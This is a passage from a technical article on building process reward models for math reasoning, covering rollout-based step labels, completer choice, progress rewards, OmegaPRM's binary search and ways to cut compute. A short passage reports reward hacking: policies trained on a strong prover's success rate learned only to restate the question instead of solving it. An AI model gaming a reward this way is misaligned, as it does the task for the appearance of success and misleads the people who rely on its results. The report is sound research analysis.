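A hard label also treats a step with one successful rollout out of eight the same as a step with eight. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* uses Bayes' rule to show why this loses information. The paper calls a step reliable if a single rollout from it succeeds with at least a chosen probability τ, then calculates how likely a step with k successes is to be unreliable. Steps with few successes are the most likely to be unreliable.

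The effect can be large. In the mixture above, with eight rollouts per step, 69% of the steps with exactly one success are wrong, compared with 11% of those with two. But the paper defines reliability in terms of value, so a correct step in a problem that the completer rarely solves would also count as unreliable.

This limits how much a stricter cut-off can help. Requiring two successes instead of one would raise label accuracy in the mixture from 93% to 96%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested different cut-offs, the trained PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2 whether a good step needed one success or two, and it fell to 29.5 when a good step needed eight out of eight. The mixture leaves out correct steps with low values, which a stricter rule mislabels as wrong.

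### Errors located too early and too late

Math-Shepherd's check covered a few easy problems. Ding and colleagues made a broader comparison on the 3,400 annotated solutions in ProcessBench. They tested the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math models and two Llama models, 3B and 8B, as completers.

Ding and colleagues had each completer make eight rollouts from every step. They took the first step from which all eight failed as the predicted location of the error, and if there was no such step, they predicted no error. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from the beginning and recorded its success rate. They call this rate "self-confidence", though it measures results rather than how sure the model is.

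A prediction was too early if a correct step got a 0, including when any step of a flawless solution did, and too late if the first wrong step got a 1, including when every step of a flawed solution did.

The early predictions were concentrated on problems that the completer seldom solved, as one would expect if they came from correct prefixes that the completer couldn't finish. The late predictions varied more between models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they were concentrated on problems it usually solved, while for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they were spread more evenly. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the Qwen model's greater ability to correct errors.

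They then looked more closely at the problems that a completer solved at least 75% of the time. When the rollouts placed the error at the wrong step in these problems, that step was usually close to the true one, and more often after it than before. The proposed explanation is that the completer can repair the original mistake at first, but fails once later steps have built on it. The same thing happened in the pens example, where the hard labels marked the error one step after the faulty subtraction.

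Overall, a completer's labels were more accurate on problems it found easy, although the late predictions alone suggest the opposite. Correct predictions were mostly on problems with a high success rate, and the share of wrong predictions was lower there. When every step of a solution passed, that result was also much more reliable on problems the completer usually solved than on those it rarely solved. This may be partly because easy problems produce fewer flawed solutions with right answers, which leaves fewer errors to miss.

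Ding and colleagues report an overall noise ratio, before any cleaning, of 56.2% for labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% for labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They define noise by the location of the first error, so these figures are presumably shares of solutions, whereas Math-Shepherd's 86% accuracy is a share of steps. If each label in a five-step solution were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of solutions would have at least one wrong label. The two results are therefore closer than they seem, although the problems and completers were different.

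Some of the disagreement may also come from the experts. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 66.7% and 95.9%. The remaining solutions needed a fourth or fifth annotator.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Flawed solutions that end in the right answer are especially difficult to label with rollouts. If the policy that wrote the solution is also the completer, the solution is itself a successful rollout from each of its prefixes. The wrong step therefore has a step value above zero, and with enough rollouts its hard label will be 1. Ding and colleagues list such solutions among the limitations of their method and describe them as a kind of noise that rollouts can't handle effectively.

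To measure how common they are, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, chose at random from those with a right answer, and checked the steps by hand. The table shows their results next to the ProcessBench shares given earlier, which cover twelve models.

| Dataset | Right answers with a wrong step, one Qwen model (Zhang and colleagues) | The same share across the ProcessBench models (Zheng and colleagues) |
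|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1% | 3.5% (7 of 200) |
| MATH | 11.9% | 18.8% (94 of 500) |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4% | 32.2% (161 of 500) |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4% | 51.8% (259 of 500) |

Both counts come from the Qwen team, so the standard for what counts as wrong is probably the same. The small difference on GSM8K means little because the ProcessBench figure is based on seven solutions. But both columns show a steep increase with difficulty, and Zheng and colleagues found the increase in every model they tested.

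Wang and colleagues checked their labels only on GSM8K, so their 86% figure is a poor guide to label accuracy on olympiad problems. If a developer samples solutions to Omni-MATH problems and keeps those with right answers, more than four in ten of the kept solutions are likely to contain a wrong step, which rollouts may well label as good.

The kind of mistake probably also matters. A wrong number usually carries through to the final answer, while an unjustified inference may leave it unchanged. Ding and colleagues trained a PRM on their rollout labels and tested it on 60 ProcessBench samples, 20 for each of three kinds of error. It was right on 15 of the calculation errors, 10 of the conceptual errors and 9 of the logical errors. The samples are small, and the team had already cleaned the labels, but the result is what one would expect from labels that depend on the final answer.

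## Choosing the model that writes the completions

Because a step's value depends on the completer, two completers can give the same step different labels even with unlimited rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* calls this policy-dependent noise and argues that correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and shouldn't change with the model that continues it. A developer who wants labels to measure value rather than correctness can accept the dependence, but still has to decide which model's success rate to measure.

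### One solution, three completers

In the pens example, the policy makes its mistake at step 4, where it writes 96 − 15 = 71. The table compares the earlier completer with a weaker and a stronger one. Its counts are also invented.

| Step | Is it right? | Weak completer, successes out of 8 | Earlier completer | Strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 12 boxes with 8 pens in each. | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
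| 2. 12 × 8 = 96 | Yes | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. The 15 faulty pens come off the total. | Yes | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4. 96 − 15 = 71 | No | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 5. 71 ÷ 3 = 23 remainder 2, so 23 packs | Follows from the wrong 71 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The weak completer usually gets 12 × 8 wrong, so it fails every time when it starts from step 1 and does better once the prefix contains the product, 96. The strong completer redoes the subtraction in most of its attempts, and often goes back to fix it even after step 5.

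The hard labels from all three completers are wrong about the first error. They place it at step 1 for the weak completer and at step 5 for the earlier one, and they show no error for the strong one. If the developer also deletes everything after the first 0, as the Qwen team did, the weak completer's labels leave only one training example, a correct step labelled bad.

Completers differ in the approaches they tend to use as well as in strength. A model will probably do better when continuing from steps that resemble its own solutions, and may fail after a correct step that takes an approach it seldom uses. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, compared rollout success with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. They suggest that unconventional reasoning in some correct steps slightly disrupts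 the rollouts.

This bias can be useful when the policy writes its own completions, because the labels then estimate how likely that policy is to reach the correct answer from each prefix, which is the information a search needs. But the completer then has the same weaknesses as the policy.

### Measured accuracy of the labels

Math-Shepherd (Wang et al.) found that larger completers made better labels. On its 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps, the cross-entropy loss between the rollout labels and the human labels was lower when the completer was larger. However, the hard-label accuracies of the 70-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, 86% and 85%, differ by only one or two steps.

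Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on three datasets: the GSM8K training set, the same set without the questions that the 160 steps came from, and MetaMath, the augmented version. Leaving out those questions made the loss markedly higher. They inferred that a completer should be trained on the questions before it labels solutions to them.

That is easy to do for GSM8K, which comes with worked solutions, but harder for a developer who has only an answer key. The risk is that a completer that has memorised an answer may produce it after any prefix, including a wrong one. On these 160 steps, the benefit of failing less often after correct steps seems to have outweighed this risk. The result also makes the 86% look like a best case, because that completer had trained on versions of the questions it was labelling.

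*Athena* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images, reports a larger gap between completers. On 50 sampled problems, the labels were 83.4% accurate with its strong completer and 78.2% with its weak one.

In January 2026, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reported a less favorable result. It used seven Qwen2.5 models as completers and compared their hard labels with the human labels in part of the PRM800K test set. Four of the models specialise in mathematics and three are general-purpose. "Instruct" models are "base" models that have had further training to follow instructions.

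| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong steps labelled bad, as a share of all steps | Correct steps labelled good, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B, base | 65.5% | 0.698 | 40% | 26% |
| Math 1.5B, instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 31% | 35% |
| Math 7B, base | 64.6% | 0.674 | 37% | 28% |
| Math 7B, instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 34% | 32% |
| General 7B, instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 21% | 40% |
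| General 14B, instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 24% | 37% |
| General 32B, instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 22% | 41% |

Unlike the ProcessBench score, this F1 is presumably the ordinary harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and F1, assuming that F1 treats wrong steps as the positive class. The paper's numbers support that assumption. It later corrects the labels in a way that can only turn 1s into 0s, and the number of true positives implied by the scores goes up, which couldn't happen if correct steps were the positive class.

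Size hardly affects accuracy in this test. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter math instruct models are tied, and the 32-billion-parameter general model does worse than all four math models. The models differ much more in the kinds of error their labels contain. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter model identify little more than half as many wrong steps as labels from the smallest base model, but they also mark far fewer correct steps as wrong. The strong and weak completers in the pens example differ in the same way, but here the completers whose labels mark fewer steps as wrong are also the general-purpose ones, so size may not be the cause.

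The accuracy is also low in absolute terms. The last two columns imply that between 41% and 60% of the tested steps were correct, so giving every step the same label could have matched the annotators 50–60% of the time.

### Why 86% became 61–67%

The two tests used different problems. Math-Shepherd's steps came from grade-school arithmetic, while PRM800K uses competition problems from MATH, where a completer is more likely to fail even after a correct step.

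The mix of right and wrong steps probably also affects the accuracy of the labels. Suppose a set of labels marks 95% of correct steps as correct and half of wrong steps as wrong. The labels are 86% accurate if 80% of the steps are correct, but 73% accurate if only half are. A sample of ordinary solutions to easy problems would contain mostly correct steps, while about half of the steps in the PRM800K comparison were wrong.

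Newer completers also seem to correct themselves more. Sun and colleagues show a completer that reaches the right answer despite an obvious error in the sixth step of the prefix. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, an LLM judge looked for rollouts that succeeded only by revising the step in question, and the paper counted those as failures. F1 improved for every completer, and most for the general-purpose models, which fits the idea that their leniency comes from self-correction.

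Finally, Math-Shepherd's completers had trained on closely related material. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap of nineteen points or more.

### Rewarding the change that a step makes

In the pens example, none of the hard labels marked step 4 as the first error, but every completer's success rate fell there. It fell by 0.75 with the earlier completer, 0.5 with the weak one and 0.25 with the strong one. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) bases its reward on this change in success rate.

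Their aim is to improve a base policy π, either by searching over its steps or by reinforcement learning. They measure what they call *progress* with another model μ, the *prover policy*, which acts as the completer:

A^μ_t = V^μ_t − V^μ_{t−1}

This is the advantage from the previous section, calculated with the prover's success rates. The complete reward for a step also includes the base policy's own chance of success:

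V^π_t + α · A^μ_t

The number α sets how much progress counts.

Setlur and colleagues use an example from *beam search*, which keeps only the best few partial solutions at each step, to show why the success rate alone is a poor guide. One partial solution has good prospects, but its next step lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another has poor prospects, but its next step raises the chance by 0.20. If the search ranks them by success rate, it can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one. Adding progress to the score makes the search more likely to keep the helpful step.

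The prover has to differ from the base policy, at least in reinforcement learning. If μ = π, the reward becomes

V^π_{t−1} + (1 + α) · A^π_t

Here V^π_{t−1} is the same for every step the policy could write next, so it doesn't affect which step the training favours. That leaves the policy's own advantage, which standard policy-gradient training already uses when it rewards only the final answer. The extra term therefore changes the size of the update but not its direction.

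A very strong prover doesn't help either. If it can solve the problem from any prefix, its success rate is close to 1 before and after every step, so the progress is close to 0 whether the step was good, bad or useless. A very weak prover has the same problem because its success rate stays close to 0.

Using a strong prover's success rate directly as the reward, without subtracting the earlier value, rewards steps that make no progress. A policy can keep that rate high by restating the question. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on this reward, the policies learned only to rephrase the question and never solved it.

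### How strong the prover should be

The paper's theory makes "neither too weak nor too strong" more precise. For a small training update of size γ, and assuming exact success rates, the improvement in the base policy is at least roughly proportional to

γ · E[ Var(A^μ) + mean(A^μ · A^π) ]

The variance and the mean are over the steps the base policy might write next from a given prefix, and E averages over prefixes. The variance is large when the prover's success rate differs widely between those steps. The other term is negative when the prover does better after steps that lower the base policy's chance of success. A good prover, which the paper calls *complementary*, therefore has to distinguish between the policy's steps without ranking them too differently from the policy's own success rate. Neither condition requires the prover to be better at solving problems than the base policy.

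One simple way to get a stronger prover is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability V, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − V)^K

To see how K affects progress, suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time before a faulty step and 5% of the time after it.

| K | Success before the step | Success after the step | Change in percentage points |
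|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | −25 |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | −41 |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | −57 |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | −61 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 56% | −44 |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 81% | −19 |

The faulty step stands out most at K = 8 and least at K = 32. The best K depends on the policy and the problem. A larger K would help for a policy that succeeds only 1% of the time, while K = 1 may already be best for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

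The formula also gives the probability that K rollouts produce a hard label of 1. Taking more rollouts for a hard label therefore has the same effect as using a stronger completer, so a developer who switches to a stronger completer may want to reduce N.

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task where a policy had to write a sequence of tokens containing a hidden five-token pattern. They set the prover's strength by changing how heavily it favoured the next correct token. Rewards from medium-strength provers were about ten times as sample-efficient as a reward for the finished pattern alone. With weaker or stronger provers, progress was close to 0 on most steps, and the prover added little.

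They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on MATH. Running rollouts during a search would take a lot of computation, so they trained PRMs to predict the success rates and calculated progress from the predictions. With best-of-4 provers, beam search was 8–10% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. It also needed less computation for the same accuracy, but the paper's figures for the reduction are inconsistent: a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the abstract, but 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest in the detailed results.

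For the 2-billion-parameter policy, a best-of-4 prover did better in the search than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The team also tried each of the three models as a prover for the others:

| Base policy | Best prover in beam search | Better prover in reinforcement learning (2B or 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 9B | 2B |
| Gemma 9B | 27B | 2B |
| Gemma 27B | 9B | Not tested |

The largest policy did better with a prover a third of its size than with itself as the prover. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the better prover even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. Both provers soon became weaker than the policies they helped train, but accuracy after training was still about 7 percentage points higher than with an ORM, and the policies reached the ORM's accuracy with about a sixth of the training.

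These results are good evidence that the strongest available model isn't necessarily the best completer. They are weaker evidence for any particular choice, since the best prover for the same policy changed between search and reinforcement learning. The experiments also used only one model family and problems from MATH, and the team tuned α separately for each policy. The theory offers a way to check a given prover, but Setlur and colleagues say it remains unclear how to design a good one for a policy that keeps changing. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) includes progress rewards among its Monte Carlo baselines.

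### Choosing, mixing and recording completers

The right completer depends on what the PRM is for, because a model can be good for one purpose and poor for another. To find mistakes, a developer needs a model that usually reaches the right answer from a correct prefix and a wrong answer from a prefix that contains a mistake. To guide a policy, the developer needs a model whose success rate changes with that policy's choices.

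A developer can first test each candidate completer by having it attempt the bare problems, say 16 times each, which takes little compute. If the completer almost never solves a problem, a 0 on a step in that problem is very weak evidence that the step is wrong, and the developer should use a stronger completer or drop the problem. Ding and colleagues found that labels were generally more accurate on problems with a high success rate, but a strong completer may repair many of the mistakes in the steps it is given. The developer can check for this by running it from a few prefixes that contain a known error. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, a small math model would have used less compute and produced more accurate labels than a general model twenty times its size.

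The completer also has to continue in the right format. Sun and colleagues used general-purpose models not fine-tuned on their problems, so they put two worked examples in the prompt to standardise how the rollouts numbered their steps and stated the final answer. Without a consistent format, a program may fail to find the answer in a correct solution and count it as a failure.

The same team averaged the estimates of two completers from different families, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, to even out differences in ability and bias. In the pens example, averaging the weak and strong completers gives soft labels of 0.5, 0.69, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.31. The largest drop is at step 4, where the mistake is. With hard labels, accepting a success from either model would not help, because the result would be as lenient as the strong completer alone.

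Another option is to label different solutions with different completers and pool the data. Ding and colleagues started with 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and added 97,000 labelled by a larger Qwen model and a Llama model. With some correction for completer strength, their PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 56.8 to 59.1. The dataset also almost doubled in size, so the variety of completers may not explain the whole gain. Pooling without such a correction repeats the problem in the Qwen team's recipe, where the same soft label means different things when it comes from different completers.

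Whatever the choice, other people can interpret the labels later only if the dataset includes some basic information:

- the exact version of the completer, and whether its training data included the problems
- the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for matching answers
- the model that wrote each solution
- the number of rollouts and successes for each prefix
- the completer's number of attempts and successes on the bare problem

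The last item shows whether a low soft label is unusual for that problem. Two successes out of eight are a bad sign if the completer normally solves the problem every time, but a good sign if it normally fails.

The counts for each prefix are more useful than either kind of label. For example, training Li and colleagues' BetaPRM requires them, and a developer can use them to estimate success rates for best-of-K provers without sampling again.

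*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* shows how to combine the counts with prior knowledge. If success rates across steps follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, a step's success rate after k successes in N rollouts follows Beta(a + k, b + N − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + N). With a = b = 1, which treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, one success in 8 rollouts gives an estimate of 20%, while one success in 64 gives 3%.

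## Reducing the number of rollouts

Whichever completer a developer picks, most of the cost of rollout labels comes from the text it generates. The number of tokens is roughly

solutions × steps per solution × N × average tokens left to write

The last factor matters because rollouts from early prefixes are longer, since more of the solution remains to be generated. For a solution with ten steps of 50 tokens each, labelling every step with N = 8 takes 80 rollouts. A rollout from the end of step 1 has about nine steps left to generate and one from the end of step 10 has none, so the average is 4.5 steps, or 225 tokens. The rollouts total 18,000 tokens, 36 times the length of the solution.

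For n steps of s tokens each, the rollouts total N · s · n(n − 1)/2 tokens, as Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) also derive in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*. The total therefore rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 20-step solution takes 76,000 tokens, over four times as many as a 10-step one.

For a dataset of Math-Shepherd's size, the number of tokens the completer generates depends on the assumed number of steps per solution. Ma and colleagues give averages of 6–7 steps per solution and 32–46 tokens per step for Math-Shepherd and PRM800K. With 440,000 solutions, 6.5 steps and N = 8, the completer writes about 23 million rollouts, or 2.5 billion tokens at 40 tokens per step. The earlier estimate of 30 million rollouts assumed solutions as long as those in MiPS. It gives about 5.2 billion tokens, twice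 as many, because longer solutions need more rollouts and each rollout is longer on average.

A 70-billion-parameter completer uses about ten times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter one. In February 2026, Pan and colleagues still described the computation needed for Monte Carlo labelling as substantial. Developers can reduce it by testing fewer steps, making fewer rollouts per step, or not using rollouts at all.

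### Searching for the first error

OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, tests fewer steps. It uses Lightman and colleagues' idea that a PRM needs labels only up to the first wrong step. If a solution ends in a wrong answer, a binary search can find that step without testing every prefix.

Suppose a solution has 16 segments, the number OmegaPRM aims for, and the first mistake is in segment 11. The search makes eight rollouts from each prefix it tests:

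1. It starts at the end of segment 8. Some rollouts succeed, so the error must be in segments 9–16.
2. It tests the end of segment 12. All eight fail, which leaves segments 9–12.
3. It tests the end of segment 10. Some succeed, which leaves segments 11 and 12.
4. It tests the end of segment 11. All eight fail, so segment 11 contains the first error.

Those four probes take 32 rollouts, whereas testing all 16 segments would take 128. In general, the search needs about log₂ n probes instead of n. It infers the other labels from the probe results. Because a rollout succeeded after segment 10, for example, segments 1 to 10 all count as correct.

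This inference assumes that every probe is correct. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 66% of the time. The search can't recover from a wrong result, because it never returns to the half it has ruled out. If all eight rollouts from segment 8 fail by bad luck, the search moves to the earlier segments, finds them sound and reports an error in segment 8. If a rollout from segment 12 repairs the error, the search moves to the later segments and reports segment 13.

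Testing every step isn't necessarily safer. A developer who takes the first failure as the error needs eleven correct verdicts in a row to find a mistake in segment 11. If each verdict is 90% likely to be correct, the chance of that is only 31%. In the pens example, the weak completer fails every time from step 1, so labelling every step would wrongly place the error there. A binary search would first test step 3 and get four successes, then test step 4 and get none, so it would correctly place the error at step 4.

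The full set of labels makes the problem noticeable, because a 0 at step 1 followed by successes at steps 2 and 3 is clearly suspicious. The binary search never tests step 1, so it can't reveal this pattern.

Sun and colleagues measured the saving on 800 solutions with wrong answers. The first two methods in the table used a fixed 48 samples per prefix. The third, their own EpicPRM, also varies the number of rollouts.

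| Search method | Prefixes tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time until the first error | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM's adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Plain binary search used 36% fewer rollouts than step-by-step search, far short of the 75% reduction in the 16-segment example. The reduction was smaller because the solutions averaged only ten steps and the step-by-step search stopped when it found an error. It checked 5.3 steps on average, compared with 3.3 for binary search. Binary search also used 45% fewer tokens. This reduction was larger because step-by-step search always begins with the earliest prefixes, whose rollouts are the longest. The comparison measured only computation, so it doesn't show whether the two methods found the same errors.

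### Keeping the rollouts in a tree

Each probe produces eight finished solutions, which a plain binary search would throw away. OmegaPRM stores them in a tree and reuses them in further searches. The root is the bare problem, and every other node holds a prefix, its rollouts, its success rate and the number of times the algorithm has visited it.

For each new search, the algorithm picks a stored rollout and looks for the first error in the part after its prefix. It uses only rollouts from prefixes with mixed results. If every rollout from a prefix succeeds, there is no wrong answer to investigate, and if they all fail, the error is probably already in the prefix. The algorithm adds the prefixes it tests before the error to the tree, along with their rollouts. It stops after 100 searches per problem or when it has no suitable rollouts left.

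The choice of rollout matters because some mistakes teach a PRM more than others. Lightman and colleagues had shown their annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers. OmegaPRM similarly favours wrong answers from prefixes with a high success rate, because the policy could have avoided those mistakes. The score for a rollout r from prefix s is

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L)

where MC(s) is the success rate from the prefix and len(r) is the length of the rollout in tokens. The team set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from its prefix succeeded, but 0.49 if only one did. Doubling the length of the more promising rollout lowers its score to 0.74.

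On its own, this score would keep sending the search back to the same few prefixes, so the algorithm adds a bonus for prefixes it has seldom visited:

U(s) = 0.125 · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to s)

After 16 visits in total, a prefix with no visits gets a bonus of 0.5 and one with four visits gets 0.1. If the algorithm had already visited the more promising prefix four times, that prefix would score 0.93, below the 0.99 of an unvisited prefix with one success in eight.

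### The 75-fold claim

The OmegaPRM paper reports that its method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step with the same amount of computation, a 75-fold improvement in efficiency. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the labels are or how much a PRM can learn from each one.

The count of 15 million labels is hard to reconcile with the OmegaPRM algorithm. If each of the 200,000 data points is one prefix with eight rollouts, the budget was 1.6 million rollouts. OmegaPRM also makes eight rollouts per prefix, so it could test only about 200,000 prefixes on that budget. At four prefixes per search, that is 50,000 searches. Even if each search labelled 16 segments, the total would be 800,000 labels, about a nineteenth of 15 million.

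The 200,000 may be whole solutions. Labelling 16 steps in each would take 25.6 million rollouts, enough for 800,000 binary searches and about 13 million labels. The numbers would then nearly agree, but the gain per label would be about five-fold. The paper doesn't break down the two counts, so this is a guess.

Many of OmegaPRM's labels also overlap because their prefixes share the same opening steps. It has 15 million labels on at most 12,000 problems, an average of at least 1,250 per problem. If the completer reliably repairs a particular mistake, the same false positive can appear throughout the part of the tree that follows that mistake. The team trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

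Binary search reduces the computation needed to label a typical solution by a factor of perhaps two to four, and the tree saves the computation of sampling new solutions. A developer shouldn't expect to get the same PRM with a seventy-fifth of the computation.

### Fewer rollouts for clear steps

Developers can also save compute by running fewer rollouts per prefix. For hard labels, the simplest method is to stop as soon as one rollout succeeds, because the label is then 1. With a limit of eight, a prefix with a step value of 0.5 needs about two rollouts on average, one with a value of 0.2 needs about four, and one from which the completer never succeeds needs all eight. In the 16-segment search, if the two passing prefixes have values of 0.5, the average total falls from 32 rollouts to 20. Stopping early gives the same hard labels as running all eight rollouts, but it doesn't give the full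 success counts that soft labels need.

For soft labels, Ma and colleagues vary N from 6 to 32 with a method called AMCS (adaptive Monte Carlo search). It measures the remaining uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works when the observed success rate is 0 or 1. On average, AMCS used about seven rollouts when the estimated step value was below 0.2 or above 0.8, and 20 when it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

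How much the adaptive method reduces the number of rollouts depends on how many steps are clear. If 80% of steps take seven rollouts and 20% take twenty, the average is 9.6. That is 40% fewer than the fixed 16 that the AMCS paper uses for comparison. The paper attributes the figure of 16 to OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, but both used eight, and the adaptive method would use 20% more rollouts than that. It would estimate uncertain values a little more precisely. At a step value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 rollouts, compared with 0.18 with eight.

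AMCS also groups the rollouts into three clusters by length and by the completer's confidence in the text, and asks for more rollouts from the most uncertain cluster. But the completer can't sample from a chosen cluster, so the method assigns the new rollouts to clusters after generating them. The final estimate weights each cluster's success rate by its size:

Σ (n_j / n) · (s_j / n_j) = (Σ s_j) / n

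Here cluster j has n_j rollouts and s_j successes, and n is the total number of rollouts. The n_j cancels, which leaves the ordinary success rate. The clusters can affect when sampling stops, but they don't improve the estimate from a given set of rollouts.

The PRM trained on AMCS data did better than the other PRMs in most of the paper's tests, but some of this evidence is weak. The paper lists MATH500 as a source of training problems and also tests on it. On two sets of olympiad problems, with a small Llama model generating four candidate solutions per problem, the AMCS PRM chose correct answers 13.9% and 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.3% and 12.8% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The two PRMs were trained on different solutions, so these small differences may have nothing to do with adaptive sampling.

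EpicPRM sets the number of rollouts by the difficulty of the problem instead of the uncertainty of each step. Sun and colleagues begin with 16 rollouts from the bare problem and add more until each of their two completers has at least ten successes. They then judge a step by comparing success rates:

contribution = success rate after the step / success rate on the bare problem

A step gets a 1 if this ratio is above 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. In the pens example, suppose the earlier completer always solves the bare problem. The faulty subtraction then has a ratio of 0.125 and correctly gets a 0, whereas its hard label was 1. With the strong completer, the ratio would be 0.75, so the step would still get a 1.

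Sampling until there are ten successes suits a rule based on a ratio because it keeps the relative error of the bare-problem success rate fairly stable. For most problems, the standard error is about 20% to 30% of the rate, whether the completer solves them half the time or 15% of the time. A fixed number of rollouts would make the ratio much less reliable on the harder problems.

EpicPRM weights each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity rather than using plain success rates. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the completer. The paper presents this weighting as a way to reduce the role of chance, but the formula as printed gives more weight to the less likely rollouts, and it is unclear why that would help.

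The adaptive search also starts earlier in the solution on hard problems and later on easy ones, because in 22,000 wrong solutions the first error tended to come earlier when the problem was harder. In the compute comparison, this reduced the number of tested prefixes by only 3%. Most of the additional reduction in compute came from making about 28 rollouts per prefix instead of about 50.

Sun and colleagues used these labels to build a dataset of 50,000 steps and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on it. They also trained the same base model separately on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data, then used each of the three PRMs to choose among 128 solutions per MATH500 problem.

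| Model that wrote the solutions | EpicPRM data | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.0% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 57.2% | 56.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.8% | 62.2% | 55.8% |

On ProcessBench, the model trained on EpicPRM data had an average F1 of 35.5, compared with 26.6 for Math-Shepherd data and 41.1 for PRM800K. The gain over Math-Shepherd suggests that a small, carefully labelled dataset can beat a much larger one. But EpicPRM also used newer completers and selected a roughly equal mix of correct and incorrect steps, so the labelling rule may not explain the whole difference.

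A trained PRM can also be used to choose which steps to check with rollouts. In *SAPO* (2026), a verifier scores every step, the method finds the first likely error, and the model that wrote the solution generates rollouts to check that point. The corrected labels train the verifier for the next round. This needs very few rollouts per solution, but they are unlikely to expose a wrong step that the verifier confidently marks as correct. Ding and colleagues' SCAN also reduces compute, as part of a method for cleaning the labels.

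### More solutions or more rollouts

A developer can also use all the available compute to sample new solutions and make no extra rollouts. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 solutions to each problem and labeled every step of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The paper calls this N = 1, because the solution itself serves as the single rollout from each of its steps. Uesato and colleagues had used the same labels for their ORM.

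These labels are crude for a single solution. All five steps of the pens solution would get a 0, although the first three are correct. Across many solutions, the errors partly average out. If most of the 32 solutions begin with the same correct step and half of them reach the right answer, that step is labelled 1 about as often as 0. The PRM then learns a score near 0.5, as it would from a soft label based on many rollouts. Later steps are less likely to recur in almost the same form, so the PRM has to generalise from similar ones.

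Eight rollouts from every step of the ten-step solution take 18,000 tokens, on top of the 500 for the solution itself. Without rollouts, the policy could use the same 18,500 tokens to write 37 solutions, each with ten labels.

Xu and colleagues tested larger values of N while keeping 32 solutions per problem. Their PRM chose among 15 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had already trained further with their own method. With N = 1, accuracy was 85.3% on GSM8K and 34.2% on MATH. Increasing N changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, while computing time rose steeply from the initial 8.5 hours on an A100 GPU.

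This shows that extra rollouts added little once there were 32 solutions per problem. The team didn't test the trade-off directly, which would have required reducing the number of solutions as N increased. Choosing among finished solutions is also the task where final-answer labels should do best.

EpicPRM made many rollouts for a small number of steps and did well, which seems to favour the opposite choice. However, its comparison with Math-Shepherd changed the completers, the solutions and the labelling rule all at once. Neither study compared many solutions with many rollouts on the same budget.

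### Scoring answers without rollouts

Final-answer labels don't show which steps in a solution are good and which are bad. MCNIG (Monte Carlo net information gain), a method from Royer and colleagues, tries to distinguish them without generating rollouts from each step. It measures how likely a language model considers various final answers after reading each prefix of the solution. The model only scores short, existing answers, so it doesn't need to generate the remaining reasoning.

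The method first samples a number of complete solutions to each problem and divides their answers into right and wrong. For a given answer y, the information after step i is the total log-probability of its tokens:

I_i(y) = Σ log p(y_t | problem, steps 1 to i, earlier tokens of y)

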